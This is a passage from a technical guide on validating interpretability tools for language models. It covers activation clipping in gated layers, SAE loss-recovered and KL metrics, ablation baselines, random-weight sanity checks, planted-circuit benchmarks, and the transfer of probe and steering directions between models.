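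Log-probabilities are a better check on folding and centring than logits. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, from TransformerLens, warns that logits will not match HuggingFace's after the default processing. Centring the unembedding does not affect the log-probabilities, so they should still agree up to rounding. If they don't, the user can switch off one processing step at a time to find the one responsible.

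A tool can read the wrong activations even when the model's outputs have not changed. In version 4.54 of HuggingFace's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple containing that array. Code that took the first item of the result had been getting activations for the whole batch of texts, but would now get them only for the first text. The models' predictions stayed the same, but Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

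nnterp caught this change on the first day because it runs tests whenever it loads a model. They check that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one, and that changing an activation changes the output. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not formal guarantees. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, for example, a model might still transform its attention weights after the point where nnterp reads them. Names can mislead too. In models that normalise after attention, such as OLMo 2, some of TransformerLens's standard names refer to a different place in the block.

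Such errors are not rare. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) compared a new library with HuggingFace and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models and found several incorrect outputs from the other tools.

The user with the gated layer needs the neurons' activations, which nnterp's standard interface did not yet offer in 2025. They can record g, u and the input to the MLP's second matrix, and confirm that SiLU(g) · u equals that input. Writing the original activations back should leave the predictions the same, and writing back the clipped ones should change them.

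### Accounting for the discarded values

Let a be the activation of one neuron on one token, and a′ its value after the step. The share of squared activation that the step removes is

removed share = Σ (a − a′)² / Σ a²

summed over all neurons and tokens. For clipping, the numerator is the sum of the squared negative activations. Two counts show how widely the loss is spread:

changed entries = number of activations with a′ ≠ a / number of all activations

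affected tokens = number of tokens that lose more than 10 percent / number of all tokens

The 10 percent refers to the removed share computed for a single token, and another threshold would serve as well.

The counts matter because a few very large activations can dominate the total. Suppose one token has a squared length of 10,000, all of it from positive activations, while 99 other tokens each have a squared length of 1 and lose half of it. The step then removes only 0.5 percent of the total squared length, although it affects 99 of the 100 tokens. The median share removed per token is 50 percent, which describes this case much better.

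For a gated layer, the removed share also depends on the arbitrary signs of the neurons. Reversing all of them changes the removed share from s to 1 − s. In the running example, clipping removes 46 percent, so it would remove 54 percent from an equivalent model with every sign reversed. The user can reverse a random half of the neurons, repeat the analysis, and see whether the chart changes. Counting how often each of the four sign combinations of g and u occurs also shows which of the neurons' behaviours clipping removes.

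None of these figures takes account of what the next layer does with the activations. If two neurons have activations of 5 and −4 and the same output weight of 1, their contributions add up to 1. Clipping removes 39 percent of the squared activation but raises the sum from 1 to 5. A useful extra figure is therefore the change in the MLP's output relative to its original length,

‖W(a − a′)‖² / ‖Wa‖²

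where a and a′ now stand for a token's whole vector of activations and W is the MLP's second matrix. It can exceed 100 percent, and here it is 1,600 percent.

A small loss doesn't show that a tool has found the right structure in what remains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. One type explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely recovered only three of the directions, while another recovered 99.9 percent of them. The opposite mistake is to treat activation as important when the model hardly uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one SAE used 593 features, and another only two, for a direction with no function beyond the first token.

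### Substituting the changed values into the model

A substitution test measures how much the model depends on the discarded values. Let L be the model's normal loss, L′ its loss when it runs with the changed activations, and L₀ its loss when the whole activation vector is set to zero. The added loss relative to full ablation is

R = (L′ − L) / (L₀ − L)

If R is 0, the step did not change the average loss, and if R is 1, it raised the average loss as much as deleting the component would.

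Researchers who train SAEs use the same test, with the SAE's reconstruction as the changed activation. They usually report 1 − R, the loss recovered. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and an SAE that always returns zero scores 0 percent (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses the same formula.

#### Why a small discarded share can cause a large loss

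Consider an invented model that chooses between two tokens. Its logit for the correct token exceeds the other by

z = −0.1 · a₁ − 3 · a₂

With activations of 10 and −1, z is 2, the correct token has a probability of 88 percent, and the loss is 0.13. Clipping changes the second activation to 0, which removes only 1 percent of the squared activation. But z falls to −1, the probability to 27 percent, and the loss rises to 1.31. Setting the first activation to 0 instead would remove 99 percent of the squared activation and lower the loss to 0.05. The removed share depends on the size of the activations, while the loss also depends on the weights later applied to them.

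The direction of an error matters in real models too. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions on about two million tokens. This changed the predictions far more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. An earlier study had found the same gap and regarded the SAEs' errors as abnormally harmful. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a fully random direction doesn't reflect this. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two randomly chosen activations as the direction, most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied considerably between layers.

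One control for clipping is to replace the clipping error on each token with the difference between two real activation vectors from the same layer, scaled to the size of the error. If clipping does more damage than this replacement, the size of the error alone does not explain the damage.

#### What the score depends on

The same L′ can give different scores depending on L₀. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and an SAE raises it to 3.3. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 11, the SAE recovers 96 percent. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 6, the SAE recovers only 90 percent against that baseline. Both baselines are in use, and Shi and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable.

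A zero baseline especially inflates scores for the residual stream, because deleting the whole stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by this measure, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. It is therefore best to report L, L′ and L₀ along with R.

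Average loss also considers only the probability of the correct next token. The KL divergence from the original predictions, the measure D used earlier for the bias of the logit lens, takes in all tokens. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) scores SAEs by

1 − D(original ‖ with SAE) / D(original ‖ with zeros)

Next-token loss and KL divergence can disagree. Inserting *ScopeSAE*'s SAE lowered the model's next-token loss, but its KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 and 83 for two competing methods, and its reconstruction error was also higher. The paper attributes the higher divergence to sharper predictions, not to faulty reconstruction. Sharper predictions may be useful for some purposes, but the altered model is still a less faithful copy of the original.

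In the running example, the normal loss is 2.10. Clipping the layer raises it to 2.16, and setting all of the layer's neurons to zero raises it to 2.25, so R is 0.06 / 0.15, or 40 percent. An average increase of 0.06 may be spread evenly over the text or come from an increase of 6 on one token in 100, so the user should also check how the increase is distributed across tokens. If the factorisation is meant to explain a particular behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, they should repeat the test on sentences that require it. When Kong and colleagues clamped negative pre-activations in selected neurons of Llama 3.1, they damaged grammar far more than general knowledge.

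The test shows whether the model's performance depends on the discarded values, but not whether the tool's chart would look different with them. To find that out, the user has to run the analysis with a method that accepts negative values, such as semi-NMF. A high score also doesn't show that a tool has found what the researcher is looking for. Shi and colleagues describe two types of SAE for board-game models, one of which recovered more of the loss than the other but represented the state of the board no better.

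### Comparing approximations with exact experiments

Measuring how clipping each of 14,336 neurons separately affects the loss takes 14,336 runs for every text. The gradient method behind attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation by the change clipping makes to that activation.

In the two-token example, clipping the second activation raises the loss by 1.19, but the gradient estimate is only 0.36. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upwards as the model moves towards the wrong answer. The same method would be exact for the logit difference z, which is a linear function of the activations, so the accuracy of the approximation depends on which output is measured.

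Running the exact experiment on a sample and comparing the results with the estimates shows how large the error is. Two figures are worth reporting: the average absolute error divided by the average absolute effect, and the share of cases in which the estimate has the right sign. Baroni and colleagues used the first to find a 49 percent error for direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small.

The best sample includes some neurons with the highest estimates and some drawn at random, with results reported separately for each group. The first group is needed because conclusions usually depend on those neurons, and the second because it can reveal neurons that the approximation wrongly dismissed. If the estimates have the wrong sign for 10 percent of neurons, a random sample of 100 measures that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

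For the clipped layer, the user tests the top 100 neurons and 100 random ones. The estimates for the top neurons have an average error of 35 percent and the right sign in 92 percent of cases. For the random neurons, the average error is 20 percent and the sign is right in 95 percent of cases. These figures would support a rough ranking, but not a claim about a particular untested neuron. Even exact results for single neurons may not add up to the effect of clipping the whole layer, because neurons interact in later layers.

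### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a ReLU neuron to zero puts it in a state that the model often encounters. Transformer components have no such natural resting state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for them and also runs its main experiments with averages. The common choices, several of which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares, are:

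| Ablation | Replacement for the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | Its average over a set of texts |
| Resampled | Its value on another text, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matching text that differs in the relevant detail |
| Peak | Its most common value |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head's output is always between 4 and 6, zero ablation mostly measures the effect of removing a constant of about 5.

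Rewriting a model's weights can change the result of zero ablation even when the model's predictions stay the same. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's value bias adds the same vector to its output for every token. TransformerLens can move this constant into the attention layer's overall bias. Suppose a head's output in one coordinate is 2.5 on some tokens and 1.5 on others, and 2 of this comes from the bias. Moving the bias leaves the head with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5. Setting the head to zero now removes much less, whereas mean ablation has the same effect in both versions. Researchers who report zero ablation should therefore state how they processed the weights.

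#### Zero, mean, peak and resampled values compared

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested four choices on three language models and a vision transformer. They replaced randomly chosen attention neurons, which are the entries of a head's weighted sum of values, in steps of 10 percent until none were left. They argue that ablation damages a model both by removing information and by producing unusual activations, so among constants, the one that does the least damage is the best neutral value. The table gives accuracy, in percent, with half of the neurons replaced:

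| Model | Unchanged | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best of the resampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |

The three constants gave similar results, with a small advantage for the peak in the language models and no meaningful difference in the vision transformer. Most of these neurons have roughly symmetrical activations centred on zero, so the three values nearly coincide. With 90 percent of the neurons replaced, zero did better than the peak in RoBERTa (11.2 percent against 6.4), but by then the model was barely working.

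Resampling did much more damage at the halfway point. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text for the language models, and from random pixels for the vision transformer. Resampling therefore gives the model misleading information as well as removing the correct information. They left out MLP neurons, so their ranking may not apply to the gated layer in the running example.

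#### When the choice changes the conclusion

Later studies mostly found that the choice of ablation method affects the size of an effect more than its direction. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that mattered for particular domains. In every domain, removing the domain's own neurons reduced accuracy more than removing those of other domains, whether the study used zero, mean or counterfactual ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same component of GPT-2 Small was most important for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation. It also classified the two components it focused on the same way under both methods, but the size of the contrast behind the classification changed.

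*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy after zero and mean ablation. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models the average activation was almost exactly zero, so replacing activations with the average was nearly the same as setting them to zero, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ from zero. The study describes the average as taken over all units in all layers. If it used one shared value for every unit, the high correlations show little about the units' own averages.

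Oskin found that the choice of replacement value mattered much more when keeping a set of components and replacing everything else. When the components that mattered for a prediction were removed, replacing them with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. But when only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampled values. Oskin explains that most of what the model writes at a position opposes the predicted token, so replacing it with zeros removes the opposition. Zero ablation can therefore make a small circuit look more complete than it is.

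Zero ablation can also be more practical than mean ablation. In reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats the results only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely. The clearer differences under zero ablation may partly come from removing the constant part of the heads' output.

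The user of the gated layer can find out how much of the added loss comes from such a constant by replacing each negative activation with the average of that neuron's negative activations, instead of with zero. Clipping to zero raises a neuron's average and also removes the differences between its negative values. If a neuron alternates between −3 and −1, clipping removes both the average of −2 and the difference of 2, while replacing with the average removes only the difference. With this replacement the loss is 2.12 instead of 2.16, so most of the added loss came from the shifted averages. The remaining 0.02 means that the model also uses differences between negative activations, which the clipped factorisation cannot show.

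### A reporting template

A short record of these measurements lets readers judge a preprocessing step without repeating the work. The right-hand column gives the invented results for the clipped layer:

| Item | What to record | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Versions, precision, folding and centring | 8B gated model, 32-bit, weights unprocessed |
| Step | Formula, layer and the activations it changes | max(a, 0) on all 14,336 neurons of one MLP |
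| Equivalence | Largest output difference before the step, and whether writing activations back unchanged alters the output | 0.00003; no change |
| Discarded values | Removed share, changed entries and affected tokens, and for gated neurons the share with signs reversed | 46%, 49% and 100%; 54% reversed |
| Substitution test | Text used, L, L′, L₀, R and KL divergence | Web text; 2.10, 2.16, 2.25; 40%; 0.07 |
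| Approximation | Sample, average error and share of correct signs | Top 100: 35%, 92%; random 100: 20%, 95% |
| Replacement value | Alternatives tried and their results | Zero: 2.16; average negative value: 2.12 |

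## Testing whether a ported tool works at all

A tool can pass every check in the previous section and still produce charts that reflect little of what the model has learned. To test the tool as a whole, one can run it on a network with random weights, on a network whose mechanism is already known, or on two networks that differ in a single property.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

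A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a tool gives much the same output for it as for the trained network, that output must come from the input or the architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to image heatmaps by randomising the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, from the top layer down and comparing the heatmaps with the originals.

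Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomised. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every layer had random weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative entries to zero at every ReLU. This clipping is its only difference from the plain gradient, so it must be what made the heatmaps insensitive to the weights.

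For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values before comparing heatmaps. The heatmaps stayed similar when they did, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Suppose two pixels have the values 10 and 1, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 in the trained network and −0.5 and 0.5 in the random one. The scores are (5, −0.5) in the trained network and (−5, 0.5) in the random one, so they have opposite signs but the same absolute values.

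Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had raised this objection to an earlier version of the study. They also found a second cause. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black and always score zero, which pushes the rank correlation of absolute values towards 1 for any two networks. On the remaining pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when one image is multiplied by two random vectors.

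Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that heatmaps of pure noise pass it easily. It also reports that randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because skip connections carry information around that layer. In that case, a correct heatmap should stay similar too. Transformers have skip connections around every attention module and MLP, so anyone who randomises only some layers should check that the output has changed. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

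Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) built tasks with a known object determining the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, and the model's heatmaps changed a great deal. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but noisy heatmaps would have passed too.

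### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the trained version, on the version saved before training, and on versions with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

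They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On Pythia 70M, the random models scored lower, so the test still separated them from the trained models to some extent. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random models in one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues had also found one in models trained on chess.

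A random network can produce interpretable features because its input already has structure. If a token's vector is x = Dz, where z has few active entries and the columns of D are directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries remain active even though the directions change, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word at almost any depth. One feature from layer 16 of the untrained Pythia 6.9B responded to "Fest" in its top examples, while a feature from layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

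Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two. The entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Reporting this entropy alongside the usual scores would give readers some evidence that the features do more than detect particular words.

The study first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title puts the fault in the metrics, which fits the evidence better. An SAE may describe a random network correctly, since the network does contain word detectors. The mistake is to treat a high score as proof that the network's computation was learned.

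*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead randomised parts of the SAE and kept the model trained. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. A third trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma-2-2B, this third version came close to fully trained SAEs. For one type of SAE, it explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained version. For another, the accuracy of descriptions was 0.88, compared with 0.90.

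A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random start still leaves a lot of room for learning. A vector of length 1 that keeps 0.8 of its starting direction can put 0.6 into any perpendicular direction, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost any useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random start. The versions with fixed random directions are the better control, and they did worse than trained SAEs on some measures. They explained only 0.58 to 0.60 of the variance, and they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing one fact without changing others, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. They matched trained SAEs, at 0.70, on classification from a single feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

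### Models with a planted circuit

A random-weight control can show that a tool's output doesn't depend on training, but not that the output is correct. Testing correctness requires a model whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr compiles small programs into working transformers, so researchers know exactly which components compute the answer. But most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, which makes them a poor substitute for trained models.

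Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value on another input. They required the output to change as it did when they made the same swap in the program the circuit implements, or to stay the same if the component was outside the circuit. Without this second requirement, two components outside the circuit could add x and −x to the output. The model would still be perfectly accurate, but removing either component would change its output.

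The collection has 86 models, and the main comparison of methods used 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and removes those that don't matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on hand-traced circuits had found no clear difference between the two. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does, rivalled ACDC.

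Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combined a planted circuit with tests on four public models. On the public models nobody knows the true circuit, so they measured faithfulness, the extent to which a circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. The final score averages |1 − f| over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so higher is better. The task in the first three columns is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names:

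| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
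| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

(Information flow routes keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, without any experiment on the model.)

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, which is worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections don't predict the effect of removing many. With a score that low, something may also have partly reversed the ranking. Information flow routes did well on the planted circuit but hardly better than chance on the name task in Qwen. Plain attribution patching did well on this planted circuit, though it had done poorly on those in *InterpBench*.

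These reversals are a good reason not to treat one planted circuit as representative of large models. The model that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained on the name task has six layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of only 64 numbers. Each of their models performs a single task, so it has too few features to need to store several in the same dimensions. Training also makes everything outside the circuit inert, whereas ordinary models have backup heads. They found that their models responded to the removal of components more like ordinarily trained models than Tracr's did, but those ordinary models were trained on the same small tasks.

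A planted model must also contain the property that might break the tool. A circuit planted in a model with plain neurons can't reveal a fault in how a tool handles gated ones. The same applies to artificial data. The best type of SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered nearly all the known directions only when they were equally common. When their frequencies ranged from about one in 300,000 to one in 16, which is closer to real data, it recovered 43 percent and the other three types each recovered 7 to 9 percent.

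Mueller and colleagues also compared units of analysis by testing how well each could be used to change one concept, such as a city's continent, without disturbing others. Averaged over layers, interventions on the continent in Gemma-2-2B had the expected result 64 percent of the time with selected SAE features, 66 percent with selected entries of the original vector, and 75 percent with directions learned from labelled examples. SAE features therefore gave no advantage over the original vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear transformations, so the linear units in the original comparison were not the best available.

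### Ablation choices inside the faithfulness score

Faithfulness depends on what replaces the removed components, so testing a tool can itself involve a preprocessing choice. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 2. If the replacements are averages that leave the model with no preference between the answers, m(∅) is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5. If they come from a counterfactual prompt with the opposite answer, m(∅) may be −4. The circuit's logit difference is still 2, but its faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

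The counterfactual prompt also largely defines the task, a point for which Mueller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues. If the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names in the sentence, the circuit must include whatever distinguishes them. If it replaces one of them with a random name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one.

Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual replacements but varied the replacements used to find it. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). On science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.04 and 0.22. They note that the advantage for counterfactual values is expected, since that search resembles the test. On the planted circuit, where the score doesn't involve replacements, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where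 higher is better). Part of the large gap on GPT-2 may therefore come from using the same kind of replacement to find the circuit and to score it.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how a study counts circuit size. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so methods that select whole components produce large circuits and score badly. To compare faithfulness scores from two studies, a user needs to know which replacement values and counterfactual prompts each study used and how it counted size.

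### Models that differ in one property

If a tool works on GPT-2 but fails on Llama, the cause could be gated neurons, RMSNorm, the training data or a bug. A matched-architecture control means running the tool on two models that differ only in the suspected property. If the tool works on the original design and fails on the variant, that property is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the problem is probably in the implementation or the task.

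Comparing public models rarely isolates the effect of one design change because developers change many things at once. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, methods for locating the carried digit in two-digit addition worked slightly on Llama 3.1 8B and not at all on Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to Llama reading a two-digit number as one token while Gemma splits it into digits. That is plausible, but Llama also has four times as many parameters and answers 96 percent of the additions correctly, compared with Gemma's 65 percent. GPT-2 Small, the natural choice for testing a tool on an older design, got none of the additions right. The eight image models in the heatmap benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues differed in size as well as architecture.

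The best existing examples are sets of models that researchers made themselves, such as Oskin's models with GELU, softplus and sigmoid, and the copies of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with and without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, but the new model keeps some of what it learned under the old design.

Even a purpose-built pair of models may not be perfectly matched. A gated MLP has three weight matrices and a plain one has two, so with the same number of parameters, the gated model can have only two thirds as many neurons. One would have to train two gated models, one with the same width as the plain model and one with the same number of parameters, and check that the tool fails on both. One would also need several random seeds per design, since two models of the same design can differ.

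### Carrying tools between models

Some tools transfer between public models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translated directions found in one model for use in another. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts, took the residual stream at the last token, scaled it to length 1, and fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's.

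They carried three tools through the map. One direction makes a model refuse requests when added to its activations, another scores candidate answers by correctness, and a probe detects positive or negative sentiment. The measure for the first two is

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

The baseline is the model without intervention, or its ordinary choice of answer. The correctness direction was tested on two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA. Averages over pairs, leaving out targets whose own tool didn't work, were:

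| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5 percent. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102 percent. The exact type of prompt matters. The general set already included 600 ARC questions, but it contained no answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question followed by an answer.

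Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score, which one can compute without any labels from the target. Let X contain the source model's vectors for the fitting prompts, with their mean subtracted, let λ be the penalty that keeps the map's weights small, and let δ be the direction to carry. Then

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

If δ lies along a principal component of the prompts, and the prompts' squared values along it add up to s, this reduces to c = s / (s + λ). With λ = 1, c is 0.95 for s = 19 and 0 for s = 0, so the map removes any direction along which the prompts never vary.

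Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the tool. For refusal, runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered an average of 99 percent, compared with 4 percent for runs with c below 0.8. This may explain some earlier failures, including the group's finding that maps fitted on one subject failed on others.

The explanation assumes that, for the prompts in question, the target's vectors are a linear function of the source's plus a constant and independent noise. If this holds, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

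sin θ ≤ κ · √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair. With c = 0.95, the angle is at most 18 degrees if κ is 1, but could be 70 degrees if κ is 3. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee success, and with the general map, coverage had almost no correlation with which pairs transferred refusal well (−0.05). The linear assumption seems reasonable for these models, since a more flexible map improved the fit only slightly.

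Successful transfer is good evidence that the refusal direction reflects something the models share, because the transferred direction changes what the target model writes and random directions don't. The evidence is weaker for the other two tools, which only read activations. Both models process the same text, so a probe that had learned some superficial feature of the wording might also transfer.

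All 11 models are transformers with gated neurons and RMSNorm, and the tools use the residual stream, not individual neurons. The results therefore don't cover the move from ReLU or GELU to gated neurons, where clipping does the most damage. Armstrong and colleagues also did not test SAE features or circuits, which they suggest may need a different kind of map.
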